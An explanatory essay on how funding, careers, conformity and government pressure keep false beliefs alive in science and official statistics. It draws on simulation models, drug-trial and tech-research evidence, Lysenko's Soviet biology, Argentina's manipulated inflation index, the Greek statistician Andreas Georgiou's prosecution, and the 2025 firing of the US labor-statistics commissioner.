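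Holman and Bruner's model of this process has twenty researchers whose methods differ slightly, so the drug looks better in some researchers' trials than in others'. From time to time one researcher leaves, and a newcomer learns a method from one of those who remain. Researchers who run more trials are more likely to do the teaching. If the remaining nineteen each run 75 trials per round, each has about a 5 percent chance of training the newcomer. If a company pays for 100 extra trials by one researcher whose method favors its drug, that researcher's chance rises to 175/1,525, or about 11 percent. Over many rounds that method spreads, and the field becomes less likely to find out that patients do better without the drug. This can happen only if methods differ to begin with, since otherwise the company has nothing to choose between.

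Public money can strengthen industry's influence on research. In the model, an independent agency funds researchers who run more than 75 trials per round, so a researcher who can run only 70 gets nothing. If a company likes that researcher's method and pays for 20 more trials, the total rises to 90 and the agency funds the researcher too. A grant meant to reward merit then helps spread the method the company prefers. Public money does help in the model when the agency ignores industry-funded trials. Holman and Bruner note that many of the industry-funded heart researchers also had grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main US public funder of medical research.

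### Evidence from drug trials

If these models describe real research, sponsored studies should look sound individually but favour the sponsor as a group. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), an updated Cochrane review, found this pattern across 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices. Studies with industry sponsors reported favourable results for the treatment 27 percent more often than other studies, and favourable conclusions 34 percent more often. Yet the sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks for bias, and somewhat better on blinding (hiding who gets which treatment). The *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to planning trials, still relies on this review.

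Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders, so that the results wouldn't simply reflect companies testing better drugs. The antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that only Effexor's maker funded, but in one of three others. Overall, a drug looked 49 percent more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. Oostrom found no sign that sponsors had designed their trials differently, at least in ways she could measure. Most of the gap arose because trials that went badly for the sponsor's drug were less likely to be published. The gap was smaller once journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance.

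This is strong evidence for biased production, at least in psychiatry. Elsewhere the effect may be smaller. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues compared similar trials of the same treatments across many fields in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*. They give a preliminary estimate that commercial funding makes the odds ratio about 10 percent more favourable. Some studies find no effect. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* reports no relationship between conflicts of interest and results that favour the funder in 178 hand surgery trials. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* also reports no link between industry involvement and effect size in heart trials, but only 12 percent of those trials had no industry money, which left few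 for comparison.

Even a modest bias matters when industry pays for so much of the evidence. According to Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials*, 68 percent of 600 highly cited clinical trials published after 2018 had industry funding.

### Social media and AI research

Research on technology companies now has some of the features Holman and Bruner warned about. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 articles in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found such ties in 49 percent of the articles, but only 20 percent mentioned any. An agency that wanted to ignore industry-funded work, as Holman and Bruner recommend, would often not know which work that was.

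A tenth of the authors also accounted for 79 percent of the support. Articles with industry ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation, and rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. We would expect this pattern if companies fund the questions that suit them. But the ties include just coauthoring a paper with a company employee, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether money changed what scientists studied or went to scientists already studying those topics. They did not test whether the industry-tied articles reached wrong conclusions.

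*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) found that 12 percent of industry-funded AI papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 2 percent of papers without funding. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another. Companies may be paying for better work, or for work that needs more computing power than universities have, so the citations alone are not evidence of bias. Undisclosed business ties are a clearer problem. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a 2024 article on AI policy did not disclose the business affiliations of five of its seventeen authors, including a vice president of AI research at Meta.

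### What the models leave out

The policy makers in Weatherall and colleagues' model never ask who paid for a study. Real ones can, and Oostrom cites some evidence that doctors discount trials with drug company funding. The model also leaves out opposing campaigners, addiction and political donations. It shows that selective sharing could have misled people about smoking, and Weatherall and colleagues rely on the historical record to argue that it did. The company in Holman and Bruner's model knows exactly how much each method favors its drug, while a real company would have to guess from past results.

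Other omissions make the models too optimistic. Any scientist in them can test the product, whereas technology companies control much of the data about theirs. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, also describe how companies can suppress unwelcome internal findings or choose study designs that are unlikely to detect harm. They point out that Meta's researchers used a lenient statistical threshold when looking for benefits to users' well-being. A later collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election used a much stricter threshold. In that study, leaving the platform appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 percent, a result that passed the usual test but not the stricter one. Stricter tests are normal when researchers check many outcomes at once, so the difference doesn't prove bad faith. But the choice of threshold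 can determine whether a result counts as statistically significant, and few readers notice it.

### How the tobacco strategy came apart

Independent research kept accumulating, and in 1964 the US Surgeon General published a widely reported account of the dangers of smoking. But the tobacco industry continued to present itself as a legitimate partner in research and policy until the 1990s, when lawsuits and leaks exposed its internal documents.

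Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), gave its library documents from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. The company sued to remove them and lost, and California's Supreme Court rejected its appeal, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library. The first research based on internal tobacco industry documents appeared in 1995. In 1998 tobacco companies settled a case brought by the state of Minnesota and had to open two document depositories, one in Minneapolis and one in Guildford, England. That year they also settled with the attorneys general of 46 states. The two settlements eventually led to the release of about 70 million pages, according to *Open doorway to truth*.

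By then, almost 45 years had passed since the meeting of December 1953. The documents showed what the companies had known and intended, though they added little to what scientists knew about cancer. This was like the readers in the earlier example learning that somebody had been picking the studies. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes, for example, a 1989 strategy paper showing that companies promoted voluntary agreements with governments while knowing that these did not work. Health officials who had treated the industry as a partner began to treat it as an opponent with a conflict of interest.

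This remedy works only if a court can force a company to hand over its records and those records contain useful evidence. If the company never collected the data, a lawsuit forty years later will not find it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues' 2025 paper describes allegations by four Meta employees that the company deleted evidence of risks to children and that its lawyers advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta has responded that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

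## How do careers and conformity keep a false belief in place?

A field can hold on to a false theory even when no company is paying for the research. Established scientists decide who gets jobs, grants and space in journals, and they may prefer people who agree with them. Those who disagree may keep quiet to protect their careers.

### When professors choose their successors

In the 1950s and 1960s, entomologists at the University of Chicago put two species of flour beetle into jars of flour, expecting the fitter species to take over. One species always died out, but not always the less fit one. The beetles ate the other species' eggs more readily than their own, so whichever species got ahead tended to stay ahead.

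Akerlof and Michaillat (2017), in *Beetles*, applied the same idea to universities. Their model has two schools of thought, one of which has the better theory. Professors with tenure (a permanent post) train students, who adopt their teacher's theory and keep it for life. A tenured professor picked at random then decides whether each student gets tenure, and those who fail leave the field. The outcome depends on two numbers:

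- J measures how well the tenure test separates the schools. It is the chance that an unbiased judge gives tenure to a candidate from the better school, minus the chance for a candidate from the worse one.
- e is the bias. Judges add e to the chances of candidates from their own school and subtract it from the chances of the others.

Suppose unbiased judges would give tenure to 60 percent of candidates from the better school and 40 percent from the worse one, so J is 0.2. Let e also be 0.2. The chances of tenure are then:

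| | Judge from the better school | Judge from the worse school |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate from the better school | 80% | 40% |
| Candidate from the worse school | 20% | 60% |

If the better school holds 10 percent of the tenured posts, its candidates face a judge from the other school nine times out of ten. They get tenure 44 percent of the time, and their rivals 56 percent. If 100 professors train one student each, about 4 of the better school's 10 students and about 50 of the other school's 90 get tenure. The better school therefore gets only 8 percent of the new posts, and its share keeps shrinking. If it had started with 40 percent of the posts, its candidates would have had a 56 percent chance of tenure, and its share would have grown.

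When e is no more than J/2, the better theory always wins in the end. When e is larger, it wins only if its share of tenured posts starts above a threshold:

threshold = ½ × (1 − J/(2e)) = ½ × (1 − 0.2/0.4) = 25 percent

Better evidence raises J, which can allow a theory below the threshold to grow. A theory with a share s of the posts starts to grow once J exceeds 2(1 − 2s)e. If the theory holds 10 percent of the posts and e is 0.2, J must exceed 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32. Unbiased judges would then have to accept about 66 percent of its candidates and 34 percent of its rivals', instead of 60 and 40.

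The economist Milton Friedman argued that weak evidence slows the weeding out of false theories in social science but does not prevent it. In the model, he is right if nobody is biased, since any J above zero is then enough for the better theory to win. With bias, the false theory can win permanently, even though its supporters are no more biased than anyone else. If the better school judged everyone impartially while its rivals kept their bias of 0.2, its fairness would put it at a disadvantage, raising the threshold from 25 to 50 percent.

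Akerlof and Michaillat's bleakest results assume that students never abandon their teacher's theory. In another version of their model some students do, and if enough of them switch, the better theory ends up with a majority whatever share of supporters it starts with. So a false theory is most likely to persist in fields where a student who breaks with a supervisor can't find a place elsewhere.

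### Evidence from medicine and from the deaths of stars

J can be low because good evidence doesn't exist or because the people who decide on promotions ignore it. Michaillat, in *The Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences*, gives macroeconomics as an example of the first problem, since nobody can run experiments on whole countries. Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, give medicine as an example of the second. In the 1830s the Paris doctor Pierre Louis found that pneumonia patients bled in the first four days of their illness died 76 percent more often than those bled later. In Edinburgh, John Hughes Bennett later treated 105 pneumonia patients without bleeding and lost none, whereas more than a third had died when bleeding was standard. An influential textbook still recommended local bloodletting in 1909, as did later editions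 until 1942.

Surgeons were also slow to give up radical mastectomy, a disabling operation for breast cancer. In 1961 George Crile published figures suggesting that it saved no more lives than smaller operations. Radical mastectomy still made up 86 percent of breast cancer surgery in 1968, and a randomised trial did not confirm his finding until 1981. Akerlof and Michaillat argue that surgeons were slow to change because trainees qualified by showing they could perform the operation, without anyone asking whether it worked.

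These cases show that doctors ignored good evidence, but they don't show that biased promotion was the reason. Doctors at the time said they would not treat the patient in front of them according to somebody else's numbers. Bloodletting also became much rarer during the 19th century because doctors accepted new theories of disease.

The economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested this more systematically by studying small fields of the life sciences in which a star scientist had died early. Akerlof and Michaillat report that the three economists' 2015 working paper found that the star's former collaborators then published 20.3 percent less, while other scientists published 7.9 percent more. Most of the increase came from newcomers to the field, and their papers were highly cited on average. Fewer newcomers arrived where the field's scientists mostly cited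 one another, or where the star had trained many students.

All of this fits the model and would be hard to explain if stars had no effect on who enters their field. But the study does not show that the stars' theories were false. Newcomers may also have stayed away for reasons other than biased judges, such as a belief that the star had already taken the best questions.

### How rewarding output weakens methods

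A hiring committee that favours no particular theory can still do damage if it judges candidates by how many papers they have published. Newly hired evolutionary biologists at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, had an average of 22 publications in 2013, up from 12.5 in 2005. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) cites these figures as a sign of growing competition and models its possible effects.

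The model has 100 laboratories, all of them honest. They test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true, and can publish a new finding only if it is positive. More careful methods produce fewer false positives but take longer. Here is what two of the laboratories in the model would produce over 1,000 rounds, if both detect 80 percent of true effects but the careful one mistakes 5 percent of false hypotheses for true ones and the hasty one 20 percent:

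| | Careful laboratory | Hasty laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 625 | 765 |
| True positive results | 50 | 61 |
| False positive results | 28 | 138 |
| Papers published | 78 | 199 |
| Share of papers that are false | 36% | 69% |

The hasty laboratory publishes two and a half times as many papers as the careful one. When an old laboratory closes, a new one copies the methods of a laboratory that has published a lot, with small random changes. Over many rounds the whole field becomes hasty, although no scientist has cheated or decided to lower their standards.

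Smaldino and McElreath then let their simulated laboratories check each other's work. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had earned from the paper. Even when half of all studies were replications, methods still deteriorated, though more slowly. Careful laboratories could do better on average, but some hasty ones were lucky enough not to be caught. These had the longest publication lists, so new laboratories copied their methods.

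Smaldino and McElreath also collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences from between 1960 and 2011. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect that exists, and for small effects it averaged just 0.24. It showed no sign of improvement, although statisticians had been complaining about low power since 1962. Weak methods therefore persisted, but this doesn't show that competition for jobs was the cause. Tight budgets or misunderstanding could have had the same result. Smaldino and McElreath also point out that many committees do try to judge quality, and that their model's pessimistic prediction applies only where success depends largely on the number of papers published.

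Akerlof and Michaillat subtract the usual 5 percent false positive rate from the same 24 percent average to suggest a J of about 0.19 for social science. The analogy is loose, because this J measures how well a typical study distinguishes a small effect from no effect, while a tenure committee can consider many studies and other things.

### Hiding what one knows

In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the economist Timur Kuran studied what happens when people don't say what they believe. He calls misstating what one knows because of social or political pressure "knowledge falsification". People often do it to keep up another pretence. For example, an official who pretends to support a policy also has to hide the facts that make it look like a mistake. The pressure can come from colleagues as well as the state, and people may partly imagine it.

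Suppose 60 of the 100 scientists in a field privately doubt a theory, but 50 of those 60 say they accept it. An outsider counts ten doubters, just as they would if only ten scientists had doubts and all ten said so. The doubters can't tell these situations apart either, so each may feel almost alone. Because most of them keep their reasons to themselves, students rarely hear the case against the theory, and many come to believe it sincerely.

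The pretence can also end suddenly. Ten scientists might all privately reject a theory but differ in how many others must speak out before they will. One will speak regardless, two will speak once two others have, and the remaining seven need three, four, five and so on, up to nine. The first scientist speaks, nobody follows, and 90 percent of the field still appears to accept the theory. But if one of the two who needed two others becomes a little braver and needs only one, that person joins the first, which is enough for the next, and soon all ten have spoken. Nobody has changed their mind about the theory, and a survey of public statements the day before would not have predicted the change.

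What people hide is hard to measure, but comparing their answers to different kinds of survey gives some indication. Kuran and Edward McCaffery found that Americans seemed more willing to reveal what they knew about controversial kinds of discrimination in online surveys than in offline ones.

*Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) describes the case of Charles Maitland, a British doctor who oversaw a child's variolation in Turkey in the early 1700s. Variolation meant giving a healthy person a mild case of smallpox to make them immune. Maitland knew it worked, but back in England he hesitated to do it in front of his colleagues. In 1722 Princess Caroline had two of her daughters variolated, and the practice quickly spread among the nobility.

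To see how much harm such pressure could do, Weatherall and O'Connor added it to a model like Zollman's, in which scientists choose between two treatments and share their results. Each scientist now chooses the treatment with the higher score:

score = believed success rate + k × (colleagues using it − colleagues using the other one)

A scientist believes that a new treatment works 55 percent of the time and the old one 50 percent, but all nine of the scientist's colleagues use the old one. Each treatment's score is its believed success rate, plus k for every colleague who uses it and minus k for every colleague who doesn't, where k is the strength of the wish to conform. If k is 0.01, the old treatment scores 0.50 + 0.09 = 0.59 and the new one 0.55 − 0.09 = 0.46. The scientist therefore uses the old treatment and produces no data on the new one that might persuade the colleagues.

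In simulated groups of ten scientists, everyone ended up using the better treatment in 96 percent of runs when k was close to zero, but in only 55 percent when k was 0.1. When k was 1, all ten used the same treatment in 99 percent of runs, but they all believed it was the better one in only about 16 percent, so using the same treatment usually didn't mean that they agreed. With five treatments to choose from and k at 0.5, the groups found the best one 19 percent of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing.

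Conformity did less harm when the better treatment had a larger advantage, because more scientists then thought it worth going against their colleagues. The model's scientists are also rather naive, since they never ask whether their colleagues are only conforming. In a model by Aydin Mohseni and Cole Williams, people take that possibility into account, and the group always reaches the truth in the long run.

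### What truth-seekers can do from inside

People who see through an official falsehood have to decide whether to say so. Andrey Kolmogorov, a great Soviet mathematician, never criticised Stalin's government in public. In *The Kolmogorov option*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defends this choice as a strategy of avoiding fights you cannot win, doing honest work on subjects the authorities don't care about, and waiting until the ideology is weak enough for people to bring it down together. Kolmogorov founded schools for gifted children and quietly protected Jewish researchers. In 1940 he published a paper supporting genetics, though he never directly attacked Trofim Lysenko, the chief Soviet enemy of the field. But he also testified against his former teacher, Nikolai Luzin, in 1936, by many accounts because the police were blackmailing him.

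In the Slate Star Codex post *Kolmogorov Complicity And The Parable Of Lightning* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander replied that this strategy does more harm than it seems to. He imagines a government that insists thunder comes before lightning, a seemingly harmless claim on which nothing depends. Nobody can announce that it is only a pretence, so curious people keep noticing the mistake and politely reporting it, as the young mathematician Leonid Kantorovich did when he wrote to Stalin's government about its economic planning. Kantorovich survived, but in the parable the authorities punish people like him, dismiss their teachers, and give the best posts to physicists who will swear that sound travels faster than light.

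In Akerlof and Michaillat's terms, J has become negative, meaning that good scientists are now more likely than bad ones to fail the test. The field therefore gets worse even if no judge favours a friend.

Alexander recommends that people who understand the situation build a "whisper network" rather than openly defy the state. They would warn curious newcomers which truths are dangerous, before the newcomers get into trouble. Such a network might also let doubters find each other and grow bolder, which could start one of Kuran's sudden reversals. But every warning is risky because the newcomer may be an informer, and the police will treat the network as an enemy even if it saves the state's best scientists.

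Neither strategy does much for the public, who hear only what the network's members say aloud. If one person leaves out inconvenient facts, others can notice that this person's reports differ from the rest. The essay *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* points out that this check fails when well-meaning people all leave out the same things. Silence can also lead to deaths. A reader of Aaronson's blog argued that Galileo could safely recant because nobody would die of believing in the wrong solar system, whereas many people died because of Lysenko's ideas. The reader suggested that speaking out might have been worth the risk if it had even a small chance of preventing those deaths. Aaronson's case is strongest where a lone protest would achieve nothing, but that is hard to know in advance when most doubters hide their views.

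### Political uniformity in social science

Some critics think a mild version of these pressures exists in social psychology, where the poll presented to Rauch found hardly any conservatives. In a 2015 article, *Political Diversity Will Improve Social Psychological Science*, José Duarte, Jonathan Haidt and four colleagues argued that researchers who share liberal values build them into their questions, avoid topics that might embarrass their own side, and do not notice because nobody around them objects. One study they criticised treated people as denying "environmental realities" if they doubted that a major ecological catastrophe was coming soon, though that is a prediction rather than an established fact.

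Duarte and colleagues accepted that many conservatives simply choose other careers, but thought that hostility and discrimination also played a part. They cited a survey by Yoel Inbar and Joris Lammers in which many social psychologists said they would be inclined to discriminate against openly conservative colleagues when reviewing papers or hiring. Bias of this kind is what e stands for, although answers to hypothetical questions do not show how people act on real committees.

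The journal published many replies. Kevin Binning and David Sears doubted the field had changed much, because it had looked at social problems from a liberal point of view since at least the 1930s. They thought disagreement with other disciplines provided some check, and that ethnic and racial diversity was a more urgent need. Anthony Washburn, Scott Morgan and Linda Skitka took the risk of bias seriously and offered a checklist to help researchers notice when they were defending a conclusion instead of testing it. A checklist would be easier than changing who enters the profession, but it relies on researchers noticing their own biases, which Rauch thinks people do badly.

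If liberal bias lets weak studies through, findings that please liberals should replicate less often. Diego Reinero, Jay Van Bavel and colleagues, including one of Duarte's co-authors, tested this in 2020. They asked people of varied politics to rate how liberal or conservative the findings seemed in 194 psychology articles that other researchers had tried to replicate. Liberal findings failed no more often than conservative ones. The team found modest evidence that strongly slanted findings of either kind replicated less well, but the statistical strength of the original result predicted replication more consistently.

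This is good evidence against the claim that liberal findings in psychology are especially unreliable, but it does not settle the complaint about how researchers frame their questions. The environmental study could replicate even if its label for people who doubted the forecast is wrong, and replication cannot test for bias in which studies researchers are willing to run.

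## What happens when a government controls the science or the statistics?

A government can close a laboratory, choose its next director and jail anyone who objects, while a scientist who loses an argument with colleagues may only miss a promotion. The Soviet government did this to biology, and Argentina's government interfered in a milder way with its inflation figures. In Greece, a statistician repaired an office that had published false figures and then spent 15 years in the courts for it. In the United States, the president fired the head of a statistics office that, as far as anyone can tell, was still reporting its numbers honestly.

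### Soviet biology under Lysenko

In the 1920s the Soviet Union had some of the world's best geneticists. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist from a peasant family, became famous at the end of that decade for vernalisation, chilling moist seeds so that the plants mature sooner. The effect is real in some crops, but Lysenko claimed huge gains in harvests and said that plants could pass such changes on to their offspring. Much of his evidence came from questionnaires filled in by collective farms, which usually had no untreated plot for comparison and whose managers had good reason to report success.

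Geneticists said breeding better wheat would take years. Lysenko promised results much sooner, and Stalin backed him. Lysenko became head of the Soviet agricultural academy in 1938. In 1940 the secret police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, who died in prison in 1943. At a meeting of the academy in August 1948, Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report, which Stalin had edited. Several geneticists renounced their views within days, an extreme case of knowledge falsification. The government then banned the teaching of genetics and closed laboratories. About 3,000 biologists lost their jobs, by a commonly cited estimate.

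Lysenko's claims became stranger once no critics were left. He taught that wheat could turn into rye and that plants of the same species do not compete with each other. Foresters who followed his advice planted acorns in dense clusters, and many of the trees died.

Outsiders could check some of the work with calculations done by hand. Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity predict that in certain crosses three-quarters of the offspring will show the dominant form of a trait. In 1939 Lysenko's student N. I. Ermolaeva reported that families of plants often departed from this ratio, and concluded that Mendel was wrong. But some departures are expected. In families of 20 plants, Mendel's laws predict an average of 15 with the dominant form, and about one family in five will have fewer than 13 or more than 17 by chance. Kolmogorov replied to Ermolaeva in his 1940 paper in support of genetics, showing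 that her families varied about as much as chance predicts, so her data supported the theory she had meant to refute. Lysenko answered that mathematics had no bearing on the question.

Foreign biologists also protested. The American geneticist Hermann Muller, who had worked in Moscow in the 1930s, resigned from the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1948. The protests achieved little while Stalin lived. Foreign results were harder to dismiss, especially the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953 and the success of American hybrid maize, which breeders had developed using the genetics that Lysenko rejected.

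Soviet physicists, whom the state needed for its nuclear weapons, read about such results. They had a professional interest in genetics because radiation damages genes. In 1955 about 300 scientists signed a letter against Lysenko, and a group of leading physicists, including Pyotr Kapitsa, Lev Landau and Igor Tamm, supported it. Lysenko stepped down as head of the agricultural academy the next year. But the new Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, liked him, and Lysenko got the post back in 1961. In the meantime physicists gave geneticists jobs in their own institutes, including the Institute of Atomic Energy in Moscow.

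The Academy of Sciences still elected its members by secret ballot. In 1964 the physicist Andrei Sakharov spoke against electing one of Lysenko's allies, and the members rejected the candidate. Khrushchev fell from power that October. In 1965 a commission examined the records of Lysenko's farm and found that he had misrepresented his results with dairy cattle, and he lost his institute.

The Soviet ban on genetics lasted about 16 years. Schools taught Lysenko's biology until the mid-1960s, so the country had to retrain its teachers and find new researchers just as molecular biology was advancing quickly elsewhere. The amount of food lost to his methods is harder to estimate, because collectivisation and war also reduced harvests.

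### Argentina's inflation figures, 2007 to 2015

Argentina's government took over the country's consumer price index. Early in 2007 it removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the index at INDEC, the national statistics office. Guillermo Moreno, the commerce secretary, had been pressing her for the names of the shops in the survey, which the law kept secret. Anyone who knows the names can push those shops to hold their prices down. The government also had a financial motive, since it had issued bonds whose payments rose with the official index.

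Official inflation then stayed at or below about 10 percent a year for most of the period, while private economists' estimates were mostly above 20 percent. Several provinces kept publishing their own indexes, which also showed prices rising faster than the official index did. But a government could call any of these estimates partisan or object that they used different methods.

From October 2007, the economist Alberto Cavallo used software to record the prices on large supermarkets' websites every day in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. In *Online and official price indexes*, published in 2013, he reported that the online index rose by about 20 percent a year in Argentina, while the official one rose by about 8 percent. In the other four countries, the two indexes were close. If supermarket websites were a bad guide to inflation, those countries should have shown a similar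 gap.

At 20 percent a year, prices rise 89 percent in three and a half years, but at 8 percent they rise 31 percent. Someone whose wages rose at the lower, official rate would have lost nearly a third of their purchasing power.

In 2011 Moreno fined consulting firms and economists, including Bevacqua, 500,000 pesos each for publishing their own estimates. Opposition members of Congress, who had legal immunity, began announcing an average of the private figures every month instead, so the fines made dissent more expensive but did not hide the inflation rate. Moreno could not block Cavallo's data either, because anyone with an internet connection could collect them from abroad.

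Cavallo, Guillermo Cruces and Ricardo Perez-Truglia ran survey experiments on how Argentines used the official inflation figures. They reported in *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (2016) that households corrected for the bias rather than ignoring the figures or taking them at face value. Someone who thinks the statistics office subtracts 15 points will read an official 10 percent as 25, and an official 12 percent as 27. So an office under political control may still supply some information if its distortions are steady.

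In February 2013 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina for inaccurate data, a step it had never taken against any country. Argentina was not borrowing from the IMF, so the censure had little immediate force, although the government introduced a new index in 2014. An election ended the manipulation. Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015 and put INDEC under Jorge Todesca, one of the economists Moreno had fined. Todesca suspended the price index for several months while his staff rebuilt it, and told people to use figures from the city of Buenos Aires and the province of San Luis in the meantime. INDEC also resumed publishing a poverty rate, which it put at 32 percent. The last official figure, for 2013, had been under 5 percent. The IMF lifted its censure in November 2016, almost ten years after Bevacqua lost her job.

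INDEC's credibility is in doubt again, this time over a delayed update to its price index. The economist Alfredo Zaiat complains in Perfil's *El fraude estadístico de Milei* (2026) that the index still uses a basket of goods more than two decades old. INDEC had prepared a new basket, but President Javier Milei's government postponed it, and INDEC's head, Marco Lavagna, left. INDEC employees protested that the government had blocked the update for 184 days, according to El Ancasti's *Trabajadores del INDEC cuestionan al Gobierno por frenar el nuevo cálculo*.

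A price index that uses an old basket can understate inflation even if every price in it is correct. Suppose goods rise by 20 percent and services by 50 percent. If services make up 30 percent of the basket, the index shows inflation of 29 percent. If people now spend 40 percent of their money on services, the true figure is 32 percent.

The consultancy Qualy estimated that the postponed index would have shown prices rising by 344.3 percent since December 2023, 15.5 points more than the official index, according to El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado*. That would make the price level only about 3.6 percent higher than the official index shows. By the same measure, the gap that Cavallo found grew to about 45 percent. Jueguen (2026), in *La inflación cortó la racha a la baja y fue de 2,1%*, reported that the official rate for July 2026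 was close to market forecasts but well below the city of Buenos Aires's own figure.

The cabinet chief, Diego Santilli, calls the index robust and says it meets international standards, in Diario Jornada's *Santilli defendió la metodología del INdEC para medir la inflación* (2026). But Política Argentina's *Los cuestionamientos de Milei al INDEC reavivan los temores por la autonomía* (2026) reports that Milei has disputed INDEC's figures on economic activity. This is not evidence that anyone is inventing prices, as officials did before 2015. But a government can still influence the result by deciding when a better method may start, and people who remember 2007 have reason to be suspicious.

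### The Greek statistician who corrected the deficit

Before 2010, Greece's statistics office was part of the finance ministry. In the spring of 2009, the government expected that year's budget deficit to be 3.7 percent of GDP. By October, after an election, the figure was 12.5 percent. Jean-Claude Juncker, who chaired the meetings of eurozone finance ministers, said, "The game is over; we need serious statistical data." In January 2010, the European Commission reported that Greek officials had deliberately misreported figures under political pressure.

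Parliament then created an independent office, ELSTAT, and Andreas Georgiou, a Greek economist at the IMF, became its head. In November 2010 he put the 2009 deficit at 15.4 percent of GDP, up from an estimate of 13.6 percent that April. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, had sent its own staff to examine the accounts, and it published his figures without the reservations it had often attached to earlier Greek data.

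International trust in the figures therefore came back quickly, but in Greece the argument was only starting. The country was cutting pensions and wages under the terms of its rescue loans, and politicians from several parties accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit to justify the cuts. For that to be true, Eurostat would have had to join the plot or miss it entirely, but the accusation let people blame a statistician for a debt that governments had run up. Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation in September 2011.

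The most serious charge against Georgiou was complicity against the state. Judges acquitted him twice, but the supreme court annulled both acquittals, the second in May 2018, which the American Statistical Association (2018) protested at the time. The charge eventually failed. A criminal court also convicted him of "simple slander" in 2016, after he publicly defended his office's figures. The American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece’s Georgiou* (2021) explains that this offence covers true statements that damage somebody's reputation. The supreme court later annulled the conviction on technical grounds, and in May 2023 it annulled a decision in a second slander case.

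Georgiou's longest-lasting conviction was for violation of duty. In 2017 a court gave him a suspended two-year prison sentence for sending the corrected figures to Eurostat without first asking ELSTAT's board to vote on them. Amstat News' *Georgiou Requests Reopening of 'Violation of Duty' Case* cites the rule he relied on, a provision of the European Statistics Code of Practice that gives the head of a statistical office "sole responsibility" for its methods and releases. The rule exists because board members who can vote on the size of a deficit can bargain over it.

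In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had denied Andreas Georgiou, the former head of its statistics office, a fair trial. The Greek courts had not acted on his request to ask the EU's court what the European Statistics Code of Practice meant. Greece challenged the ruling in June and withdrew the challenge in July, according to Amstat News (2023). The Greek supreme court reopened the case, and in September 2025 its deputy prosecutor accepted that the trial court had misread the code and proposed annulling the conviction, according to *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (2025).

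The supreme court has now done so. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) reported the ruling on September 14, 2026, and bankingnews.gr's *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026) describes it as the end of the prosecution.

Georgiou won, but his successors will have noticed what he went through. The American Statistical Association's *Open letter from the American Statistical Society on Andreas Georgiou’s legal ordeal* quotes the German data scientist Katharina Schueller, who warned in 2021 that the case would affect Greek statisticians' incentives for a long time. The officials who produced the false figures before 2010 faced nothing comparable, so a statistician comparing the two outcomes would conclude that it is safer to leave a wrong number alone than to correct it.

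### The US Bureau of Labor Statistics

On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimated that US employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. The cut was less than 0.2 percent of all US jobs, but almost nine-tenths of the growth first reported for those two months. President Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, that day. He called the numbers "rigged", according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*.

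Trump offered no evidence, and the bureau routinely revises its estimates when late replies arrive. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed commissioner in his first term, called the firing groundless.

The figures the BLS has published since the firing are a fair test of whether the government captured it. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reports that the bureau published job losses for some months of 2025 and 2026, as well as a jump in inflation. On August 7, 2026, it announced its largest downward revisions since the ones that preceded the firing. Suppose someone had put the chance of capture at one in five, or odds of 1 to 4. If an honest office is ten times as likely as a captured one to publish such a revision, the odds fall to 1 to 40, and the chance of capture to about 2 percent. This is better evidence than any official's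 promise, but it isn't proof, because a careful manipulator might let some bad news through.

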